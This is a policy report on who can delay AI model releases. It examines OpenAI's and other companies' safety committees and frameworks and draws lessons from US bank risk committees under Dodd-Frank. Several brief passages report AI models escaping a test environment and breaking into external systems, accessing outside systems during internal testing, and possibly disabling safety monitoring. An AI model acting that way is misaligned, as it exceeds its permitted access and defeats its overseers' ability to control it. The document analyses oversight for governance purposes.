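# What makes an AI company's safety committee able to delay a release

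## How a release is decided and what a risk committee does

A safety committee, usually a group of board members, oversees the safety of an AI company's models. Several AI companies have one, or an officer with a similar job, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would have independent board committees for safety. Supporters hope that when a model is not ready, someone other than the people selling it can make the company delay its release.

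The risk committee of a bank's board is an older counterpart to an AI company's safety committee. It oversees how much risk the bank takes and how it measures that risk. In 2010 Congress required large US banks to have one, and economists have since measured what happened to risk-taking at the banks affected. AI companies have no comparable record yet, so banks are an obvious place to look for guidance. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a bank's risk committee mostly sets limits on a business, while a safety committee may have to stop a particular product.

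### From a trained model to a release

A company releases a model when it makes the model available to customers or the public. Its own staff often use the model before then, which counts as internal use. The company can later withdraw a released model if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once it publishes them. Objections to publishing the weights are therefore useful only before publication.

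OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published its steps for deciding a release in some detail, so this section uses it as the example. Titles and powers differ at other companies.

The first step is testing, which OpenAI does during training and again before release. Staff then compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold opens a new route to such harm. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and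 Critical models also need them during development.

Comparing a test result with a threshold takes judgement. For example, a model is rated High in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Two competent people could look at the same scores and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful". Senior people see a result only after somebody has interpreted it.

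Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. As OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The committee's role is the least clear of the three, because "oversee" could mean voting beforehand or being briefed afterwards.

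If the answer is yes, the company releases the model with a system card, a document that describes the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) covers attempts to get around the model's safeguards and cases where the model might deceive users. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research.

Astra also shows how a threshold works in practice. Two days before the date on the card, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, the company was to halt development of such a model until it had specified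 safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That is a real condition, but OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether the model meets it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the release decision turns from what the model can do to whether the safeguards are good enough, a question that leaves more room for judgment.

The framework has been changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test. That incident did not involve a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly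 treats research, internal use and release as separate stages with separate protections. A committee whose authority begins at release has no control over research or internal use.

### Boards, committees and management

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive. The chief executive and the other executives, called management, run the company. Most directors have other jobs, meet several times a year, and depend on management for nearly everything they know about the business.

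Boards therefore leave daily decisions to management and give specialised work to committees of directors. Nearly every listed company, for instance, has an audit committee, which checks how the company produces its accounts so that the other directors do not have to learn the technical detail. However, directors who are not on a committee may stop thinking about its subject.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a board to delegate almost any of its powers to a committee. The exceptions include changing the bylaws and approving matters, such as mergers, that the statute puts to a shareholder vote. Releasing a product is not an exception, so a board could give a safety committee the final word on every release. The board could ordinarily take that power back with another resolution. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts,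 but they cannot delegate their duty to pay attention.

Safety committees can have very different powers. One board may authorise its committee to decide whether a release goes ahead, while another may ask its committee only to monitor and report back. The two can look identical from outside, with the same name, the same page on the company's website and perhaps even the same members.

### How banks organise the job

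A bank makes money by taking risks, so nobody expects its risk committee to eliminate them. The board first decides how much risk to accept and records this in a risk appetite statement. For example, a board might accept no more than a 1% chance of losing $200 million in a day. The chief risk officer, who runs the bank's risk management, translates the statement into limits for each trading desk and lending unit and reports when someone exceeds them.

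An AI company's safety framework is the closest thing it has to a risk appetite statement, because it also sets in advance how much risk is too much. It is harder to tell when a model has crossed such a limit than when a trading desk has. The desk's losses are known in dollars by the next morning, but no one can look up that quickly whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon.

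Banks usually divide the work of controlling risk into three lines of defence:

- The units that take the risks, such as lenders and traders, answer for the risks they take.
- Risk management staff under the chief risk officer set limits and check those units.
- Internal auditors check both, and typically report to the board's audit committee.

A trader whose bonus depends on a deal should not be the last person to judge it, and the people who check the trader can get lazy or too friendly, so someone should check them too. At an AI company, the first line of defense would be the research and product teams, the second the safety staff who test models, and the third an auditor who asks whether the tests happened as described. The comparison fits the second line less well, because a bank's risk staff do not make trades, while the people who best understand a new model are often the ones who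 built it. OpenAI's advisory group draws leaders from across the company, and how independent a check such a group can provide depends on who is in it.

Bank Director's *A New Mandate for Risk Management* describes two bank risk committees around 2011. Bank of New York Mellon's committee met eight to ten times a year and devoted one meeting to the bank's appetite for risk. The chief executive and the president attended much of each meeting but could not vote. The chief risk officer met privately with the committee, and the members also met without managers. The chair, Nicholas Donofrio, a former IBM engineer, banned acronyms and admitted that most members were "not financially savvy people". At First Horizon National, a bank about a tenth of the size, the chief executive was a member of the committee, along with four independent directors. Its members received a report of more than 100 pages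 every quarter.

### The American rules

The mandate started with Senator Charles Schumer, who in May 2009 proposed a risk committee for every public company. Congress kept the idea but limited it to large financial firms. In a press release quoted by Bank Director, Schumer's office had promised that "boards will never again be able to say they did not understand" the risks their firms were taking. His office wanted directors to know more, but it did not mention in that sentence directors stopping anything.

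The provision became section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve, which supervises the holding companies that own most large US banks, set the details in Regulation YY. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post in which four economists summarize their own research, reports that publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee by July 1, 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer by January 1 of that year. In May 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion.

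The dollar thresholds may change again. Berry (2026) reported in October, in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, that Federal Reserve officials plan to raise the size at which tougher standards begin. By December they were working on a proposal to adjust fixed dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. It is not yet clear whether the risk committee threshold will change.

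Today's requirements come in two nearly identical versions. One, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies With Total Consolidated Assets* (2023), applies from $50 billion up to $100 billion. The other, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies With Total Consolidated Assets*, applies from $100 billion and adds duties on liquidity, meaning the bank's ability to pay what it owes when it owes it. Under both:

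- The committee must have a written charter from the board, report directly to the board, and do nothing except oversee risk management.
- Its chair must be an independent director who has not worked for the bank in the past three years and has no close relative who was an executive officer there in that time.
- At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.
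- The committee must meet at least once a quarter and keep full records, including its decisions.
- The chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and the bank must set the officer's pay so that it does not discourage an objective view of the risks.

Having the officer report to both the chief executive and the committee is probably the cleverest item on the list, because an officer who reports only to the chief executive can take bad news only to the person with the most reason to dislike it. The other items are fairly weak. The detailed test of independence applies only to the chair, and one experienced member is enough however large the committee is.

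A committee that met only once a quarter would also be slow by AI standards and could miss an entire release. OpenAI dated its system card for GPT-6 Astra September 3, 2026, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on November 17.

The largest gap is that the rules do not require a bank's risk committee to vote on new products. The committee approves the bank's risk-management policies. At banks of $100 billion or more, it also approves the plan for an emergency shortage of funds, and the bank cannot make a material change to that plan until the committee agrees. But under the liquidity rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, senior management must approve a new product before the bank offers it, and must consider whether its liquidity risk fits within the tolerance the board has set. This approval is the closest equivalent in the rules to a release decision.

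### Four steps to a delay

For a safety committee to delay a release that should wait, a warning must first reach it. Someone must find the problem, and nobody can soften or drop the warning on the way up. The members must then understand the warning well enough to tell it from the routine caveats that accompany every model. They must also be willing to act on it against the wishes of a chief executive they may like and who may have helped choose them. Finally, the full board must not reverse their decision, and management must not release the model anyway under the label of a "preview".

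Each step depends on the ones before it. Call the probabilities p1 to p4, where p2 is the chance that members understand a warning given that it reached them, and so on. Then:

P(delay, given that one is needed) = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at any company. If p1 to p4 are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their product is 0.168, so a needed delay happens about 17% of the time even though none of the four is terrible alone. The table shows the effect of perfecting one step and leaving the others unchanged.

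| Step made certain | Chance that a needed delay happens |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The warning reaches the committee | 21% |
| Members understand it | 24% |
| They are willing to act | 28% |
| Their decision holds | 34% |

Perfect information raises the chance that a needed delay happens by about four percentage points, while a decision that always holds doubles it. Making a step certain divides the overall probability by that step's old probability, so fixing the weakest step helps most. Even with a 0.9 chance of success at every step, a committee fails to secure about a third of the needed delays.

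The table holds the other steps fixed, but in a real company they would probably change. Directors may be more willing to make a decision if they know it will stand. If their willingness rose from 0.6 to 0.75, the total would reach 42%. But management might tell a stronger committee less. If the chance that a warning arrives fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and willingness stayed at 0.6, the total would be 21%, and most of the gain from the stronger power would be lost.

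The 17% covers only delays the committee causes, and management will postpone some unsafe releases on its own. The formula also ignores false alarms, so a committee that blocked every model would score 100%, although no company would keep it for long.

### What bank studies measure

Economists who study risk committees measure risk and performance, and their statistics do not directly record any of these four steps. The research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog relies mainly on how much a bank's share price moves from day to day. It also uses tail risk (the size of a bank's losses in its worst outcomes), the expected chance of default, the use of derivatives, and loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. None of these measures counts the deals or products that a committee postponed.

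Neither lower risk nor unchanged risk shows whether a committee is working. The four economists point out that a bank that trusts its own oversight may decide it had been too cautious and take more risk. A finding of no change could therefore come from a committee that everyone ignores, or from a competent one whose bank uses the extra confidence to expand.

Drawing lessons for AI companies from bank risk committees means inferring from one industry to another and from measured risk to the ability to delay a release. The inference is stronger for whether directors hear about problems and understand them, since directors in both industries need staff to bring them bad news and need to follow technical material. Banks offer much less evidence about whether a committee's decision to delay would stand, because the American rules don't give a risk committee any product decisions that could be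 overturned.

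## Who can stop a release at the main AI companies

American company law does not require AI companies to have a safety committee. In a law article on the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose an amendment that would require AI startups to have one. For now, the companies mostly decide themselves who can hold back a model and how much of the arrangement to publish.

OpenAI's documents are clear about who normally decides whether to release a model, but not about whether the board's committee can overturn that decision alone.

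### The chief executive decides at OpenAI

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the role of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group decides whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear, and it can ask for deeper research, including work by outside experts. If a model has crossed a threshold, the group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

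At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The safety group cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice, because management can decide without it. In OpenAI's words, the group does not have the ability to "filibuster".

Management appoints the advisory group's members and its chair, who has the final say within the group. Members serve one-year terms, so a chief executive could wait for an objector's term to end instead of dismissing them. Unlike the chief risk officer of a large American bank, the group has no duty under the framework to report to the board.

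Management can also reject the advisory group's recommendations on proposed changes to the framework. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker protections. Before doing so, it must confirm that the competitor has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit OpenAI somewhat, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

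The framework is also out of date. In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical threshold. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that the company rated Astra as Critical without revising the framework first. Anyone who reviewed Astra's safeguards at that point had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

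OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers important agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) used only inside the company, if they substantially advance what OpenAI's models can do. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, is narrower. It deals mainly with released models and covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

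For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, redacted where it thinks necessary. It does not promise to publish the advisory group's recommendation, although employees can ask for a summary. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the chief executive followed the group's advice or overruled it.

### Can the board's committee refuse alone?

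OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). At that stage, OpenAI had not said the committee could stop a release.

OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the changes and gave the committee a new power. The committee would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

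The sentence could mean that the committee and the board each have the authority to delay a release, or that they have it only together. In the second case, a committee that wants a delay must first persuade the other directors, including Altman.

OpenAI's next two descriptions differ on whether the committee can delay a release by itself. In February 2025, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* gave the committee "the authority to delay a release" and did not mention the full board. Two months later, the *Preparedness Framework* promised the committee "visibility into processes" and let it review decisions and demand reports from management, but gave the power to reverse a decision to "the Board". Under the April wording, the committee has to ask the board to change a decision.

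The strongest wording on the power to stop a release dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on certain conditions. According to the passage quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee may require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Management therefore cannot answer an objection merely by showing that the model passed the framework's tests.

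This passage doesn't fully settle the committee's powers, because the agreement also ties them to the committee's practice before the restructuring, which is itself in doubt. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. A written consent of the nonprofit's board sets out the scope of that authority, but OpenAI has not released it, so outsiders have to rely on summaries. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release the document.

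Journalists tend to describe the committee's power more forcefully than its chair, Kolter, does. O'Brien wrote that the panel could "halt" a release, and Inside Philanthropy reported in August 2026 that it could "require" fixes or delays. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays" until certain safeguards were in place. He later testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice "formally requested" a delay. He may just be choosing polite words. As long as management agrees to every request, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is requesting a delay or ordering one, and the difference would matter only if management refused.

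The October 2025 agreement probably deserves the most weight because it is more recent than the other formal descriptions, it names the committee as the holder of the power, and OpenAI made the commitment to public officials who can enforce it. So the committee can probably order a halt without a vote of the full board. The published passages do not make clear whether the full board could then overrule the committee.

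It is also unclear whether the committee must approve a release before it goes ahead. Not For Private Gain describes the committee's power as an approval right, which, taken literally, would be a consent rule, under which no release can go ahead until the committee votes to approve it. A power to halt sounds more like a veto rule, under which a release goes ahead unless the committee votes to stop it. Kolter's testimony referred to a "final review" of models, which suggests that the committee normally sees a model before its release, but a review does not have to end in a vote. If the committee has only a veto, the release goes ahead even if members are still waiting for an answer on launch day.

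The same drift appears in control of the safety rules. In September 2024 OpenAI planned an integrated safety and security framework that the committee would approve. Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, changes go through management. Under the 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company presents material changes to the committee "for oversight". These are not all the same document, so the committee may not have lost a power it once had. Still, the power to approve the rules would let the committee tighten them before a dispute arises, while oversight may only let it complain.

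The *Frontier Governance Framework* also refers readers to the 2025 appendix for details of how OpenAI governs releases. In May 2026, the company was therefore still relying on a description in which the chief executive decides and "the Board" may reverse the decision, although it had two boards by then.

### Where the committee sits and who is on it

Since the restructuring, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group when the restructuring closed, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation nevertheless has special voting rights that let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

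The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety across both organisations, which gives it some backing that an ordinary board committee lacks. If the Group's management ignored an order to halt a release, the Foundation could replace the Group's directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. Because this would be a drastic response to a dispute over a short delay, the power is probably useful mainly as a threat.

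Nearly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the threat. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also became a director of the Group. Kolter attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, and O'Brien reported that the agreement with California also gives him access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. OpenAI promised that within a year a second Foundation director would have no vote on the Group's board.

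Paul Christiano appears to fill that second place. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep AI systems aligned with human interests. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that Christiano was joining the boards of both organisations, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement specifies that Christiano is a director of the Foundation, a member of the committee, and only a non-voting observer at the Group. The Foundation also said that Christiano was a senior technical adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and would stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role.

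The committee probably had five members in late 2026:

- Zico Kolter, the chair
- Paul Christiano
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency
- Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony Corporation

Seligman's membership is the least certain of these. She was on the committee when OpenAI named its members in September 2024, and the committee still had four members in November 2025. Inside Philanthropy reported in August 2026 that D'Angelo and Nakasone were members.

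The Foundation's board presumably votes on who joins and leaves the committee, since it is a committee of that board. Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024 but stayed on the board, so he may still have a say in who serves. Outside shareholders have less influence. Not For Private Gain notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the Group's directors in any twelve months. Such a vote would not affect Kolter or Christiano, because neither is a director of the Group. It could remove the other committee members from the Group's board but would not, by itself, remove them from the Foundation's.

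### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI had said this team identified, forecast and measured potentially catastrophic capabilities. The report came weeks after the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeat the account without independently confirming it.

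An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The outlet admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides say that senior staff, each responsible for one kind of risk, work within the company's existing structure. Constantin reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether several specialists under one head of safety still count as a team. Only a few months earlier, the *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. OpenAI did not mention that position in its reply.

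Constantin worried that no single team now looks at all the risks together. OpenAI could fairly answer that Jain does, but one executive can't replace a group of people who compare risks every day. Some dangers involve more than one subject. The *Preparedness Framework*, for example, warns that a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods could disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on for every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist might catch this, but finding such problems is the job of a dedicated preparedness team.

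The reorganisation did not change anyone's formal power over a release. The preparedness team had only supplied evidence, and the chief executive kept the final decision, subject to whatever powers the board's committee has.

### Two people and a trust at Anthropic

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, assigned the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the two officers decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether it could go ahead. If they concluded that a model did not need stronger safeguards, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before proceeding, but they did not need the board's agreement.

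The officer's duties included approving training and release decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, securing enough staff and money for the work, and interpreting the policy where it was unclear. Employees could report violations to the officer, who had to tell the board about any that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took over the post in 2024.

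On paper, an officer who must approve a release can delay it by refusing, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was a senior executive who worked alongside the chief executive, so the arrangement depended heavily on one person's willingness to oppose a close colleague. Anthropic issued a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, organised around regular risk reports, so the officer's powers may now differ from the 2024 terms.

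Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They can elect and remove directors through a special class of shares, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually choose a majority of the board. The 2024 policy also required management to share with the trustees the same decisions and evidence that it shared with the board.

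The trust cannot vote on a release. If trustees thought a model unsafe, they could raise the alarm, or replace directors in the hope that a new board would restrain the chief executive. By the time they had found and elected new directors, the model would probably be on sale. The trust is therefore better suited to correcting a company that has been careless for a long time than to stopping an imminent launch. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

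### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a critical capability level could become generally available only after an appropriate governance body judged its safety case adequate. Google's examples of such bodies were DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

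That is close to a consent rule, and in that respect it is firmer than anything OpenAI has published about its board committee. But the councils are part of management. The framework also did not specify which council would decide in a given case, so an outsider cannot tell whose refusal would stop a release. In September 2025 Google extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal use.

In 2021, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve either company's releases of models above a certain capability level. Some of its members therefore did not answer to OpenAI's chief executive, but they were hardly neutral, because Microsoft sold products built on the same models. Neither the *Preparedness Framework* nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives this board any role.

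Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework left decisions to unnamed senior managers. They could not release a model rated high risk until safeguards had reduced the danger, and they had to stop developing one rated critical. These rules were fairly strict, but management both rated the models and applied the rules.

Less is clear about who can stop a release at xAI, which develops Grok and is now part of SpaceX. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI proposed making particular employees responsible for particular risks. This is useful, but it does not create a check on the chief executive if those employees work for him.

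The table compares the arrangements. For companies other than OpenAI, it uses the dated policies described above, which the companies may have changed since.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Can a committee refuse alone? | Who appoints and removes its members | Internal use | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Probably, since October 2025 | Presumably the Foundation's board; management appoints the advisory group | Partly covered | Frameworks, test results and reasons for release; not the document defining the committee's authority |
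| Anthropic (2024 policy) | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No committee decides; the officer could withhold approval | Trustees choose their successors; unclear for the officer | Partly covered, including security of the weights | Policy and summaries of assessments |
| Google DeepMind (2025 frameworks) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An "appropriate" internal council | Apparently, for models past a critical level | Unclear; the councils belong to management | Some large-scale use | Framework and reports on models |
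| Meta (2025 framework) | Internal reviewers, with outside advice | Senior managers | No such committee described | Not applicable | Development stops at the critical level | Framework |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Employees responsible for each risk | Unclear | No such committee described | Not applicable | Unclear | Framework |

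## What changed when US banks had to set up risk committees

Simply comparing banks with and without a risk committee would be misleading, because for a long time banks chose whether to have one. A bank with a large, complicated trading business is more likely to want a committee and also more likely to get into trouble. Committees could therefore look harmful even if they all helped.

The Dodd-Frank Act gave economists a way round this problem. When it became law in July 2010, many of the large banks it covered already had a risk committee, and the rest had to set one up. Economists call this a natural experiment, which resembles a medical trial except that nobody assigned the banks to their groups at random.

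Some banks set up risk committees by choice (voluntary adopters), and others did so because Dodd-Frank required it (mandated adopters). The mandated adopters matter more for AI policy, because a government that requires safety committees wants to know what happens at companies that would not otherwise have had one.

### The banks that had to add a committee

Economists usually study such a law with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much risk changed at the banks that had to act, then subtract the change over the same years at similar banks that did not have to. The result is the estimated effect of the law. A recession that hits both groups equally does not affect the estimate. The method assumes that, without the law, risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which nobody can check directly.

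*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) used this method and found no evidence that a risk committee or a chief risk officer changed how risky a bank was. An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), started with 94 publicly traded banks that had at least $3 billion in assets at some point between 2005 and 2015. Of these, 52 were above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and in mid-2014, the date that determined which banks had to comply. Fourteen of the 52 had no risk committee when the law passed, and they were compared with the 38 that did.

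Banks had almost five years to comply, so the researchers left out each bank's transition years. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, for example, they counted the years up to 2010 as "before" and the years from 2013 as "after", leaving out 2011 and 2012.

Their main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns. The table shows the averages.

| Group | Daily volatility before | Daily volatility after | Change |
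|---|---|---|---|
| 14 banks that had to add a committee | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |
| 38 banks that already had one | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |

Risk fell sharply in both groups, partly because the earlier years include the financial crisis. It fell by 0.9 percentage points at the banks that added a committee and by 1.3 points at the comparison banks. The difference-in-differences is −0.9 − (−1.3) = +0.4 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

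The researchers then adjusted for size, profits, capital and other features of each bank with a regression:

Risk = β0 + β1 × Treated + β2 × After + β3 × (Treated × After) + controls

"Treated" equals 1 for the banks that had to add a committee, and "After" equals 1 for the later years, so the coefficient β3 measures the effect of adding a committee. It was +0.1 percentage points when any risk committee counted and −0.1 points under a stricter definition, which required the committee to stand alone, have an independent chair and meet at least quarterly. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and the results for tail risk (here the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days) were similar. Even the stricter definition leaves out members' competence, because the researchers could not judge objectively from company biographies whether members understood risk.

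The comparison group was a sensible choice. Dodd-Frank also introduced stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in an imagined crisis, and new limits on trading. Both groups of banks were large enough to face most of these rules. With much smaller banks as the comparison, the effects of the rules might have been mistaken for effects of the committees. However, Dodd-Frank also set standards for existing committees, and if it improved all of them, this comparison would not show the improvement.

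The assumption that the two groups of banks would otherwise have followed parallel paths is also doubtful. Their volatility was similar before the crisis, but during it volatility rose more at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall there afterwards. This would make the new committees look less effective than they were. But the estimated effect was still about zero when the researchers excluded 2008 and 2009.

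They also tried a regression discontinuity, which compares banks just above a legal threshold with banks just below it. An $11 billion bank and a $9 billion bank should be much alike apart from the law. This test found no effect either, but it needed a wide band, from $3 billion to $17 billion, and the main version still had only 69 yearly observations.

Fourteen banks is a small sample, and a rough calculation from the rounded coefficients suggests that the data can't rule out a fall in volatility of about 10% under the looser definition of a committee, or about 20% under the stricter one. The study is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

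One measure that did change was the expected default frequency, a commercial estimate of a bank's chance of defaulting within a year. It fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at banks that had to adopt a committee meeting the stricter definition, which is a large drop compared with the sample average of 0.6%. The researchers' table shows a drop of about the same size when the crisis years are excluded, and it is still statistically significant for the looser definition of a committee, although they wrote in their 2019 conclusion that the result disappeared in those tests.

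The published version extended the data to 2018 and added bad loans as a fifth measure of risk. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, the four economists counted the results of 120 variations on their tests, covering both committees and chief risk officers. Risk fell significantly in 3% of the variations, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the other 83%. Chance alone would produce a significant fall in roughly 3%. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but the variations reuse the same banks, so they are far from independent.

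Some of the evidence that oversight raised risk came from the appointment of chief risk officers. In the 2019 version, appointing one because of the law was associated with a 23% rise in volatility relative to the typical bank. But only four banks did so, and the effect disappeared without the crisis years, so this is weak evidence.

### When a committee is worth having

One explanation for the null result is that the banks that would benefit from a committee already had one. LeBow College of Business, part of the university where one of the researchers teaches, suggests this in its summary *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023). Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues develop the idea into a theory and test it in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (March 2026).

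A board committee takes up directors' time and can let the rest of the board lose interest in its subject. Its members can also become a clique, voting as a bloc and keeping information from the other directors. Microsoft's board has no committee for its enormously valuable cloud business because such a committee would find it hard not to interfere with the people running it.

A committee is worth these drawbacks when the full board needs specialised work that it cannot do well itself. Directors of a simple bank can judge most risks from the accounts, which the audit committee already checks, but directors of a complex bank need estimates of future losses, and there is no standard rulebook for producing them. Someone has to check that the estimates cover all the important risks, that different parts of the bank calculate them in the same way, and that traders stay within their risk limits.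 The theory predicts that a board acting for its shareholders will set up a risk committee if the bank is large and complex, or if it has little capital to absorb losses from mistakes.

The researchers also considered the possibility that a chief executive who dominates the board might stop it from creating a committee, or allow only one that approves whatever management proposes. A board might also not realise that a committee would help until something goes wrong.

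The researchers tested these ideas on banks in 2006, before the crisis and before anyone was discussing a mandate. Large, complex banks and banks with thinner capital were more likely to have a risk committee, although the link with size and complexity was not significant in every version of the test. Evidence that powerful chief executives prevented committees was weaker. Banks where more directors had joined after the current chief executive were less likely to have one, but only when the researchers included all their control variables at once.

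The case for a risk committee probably applies rather well to AI companies. Directors cannot judge a model's danger from the accounts, staff have no settled rules for measuring it, and checking the measurements takes time. This part of the theory applies more easily than the part about capital, because a company's capital cannot absorb a catastrophe that happens to other people.

### Willing and unwilling adopters

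Stulz and colleagues first checked whether risk committees had helped banks during the crisis. Of 61 banks that were above the later $10 billion threshold in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. In 2007 and 2008, those 24 did no better than the other 37 on volatility, tail risk, bad loans or share returns, and their return on assets was lower.

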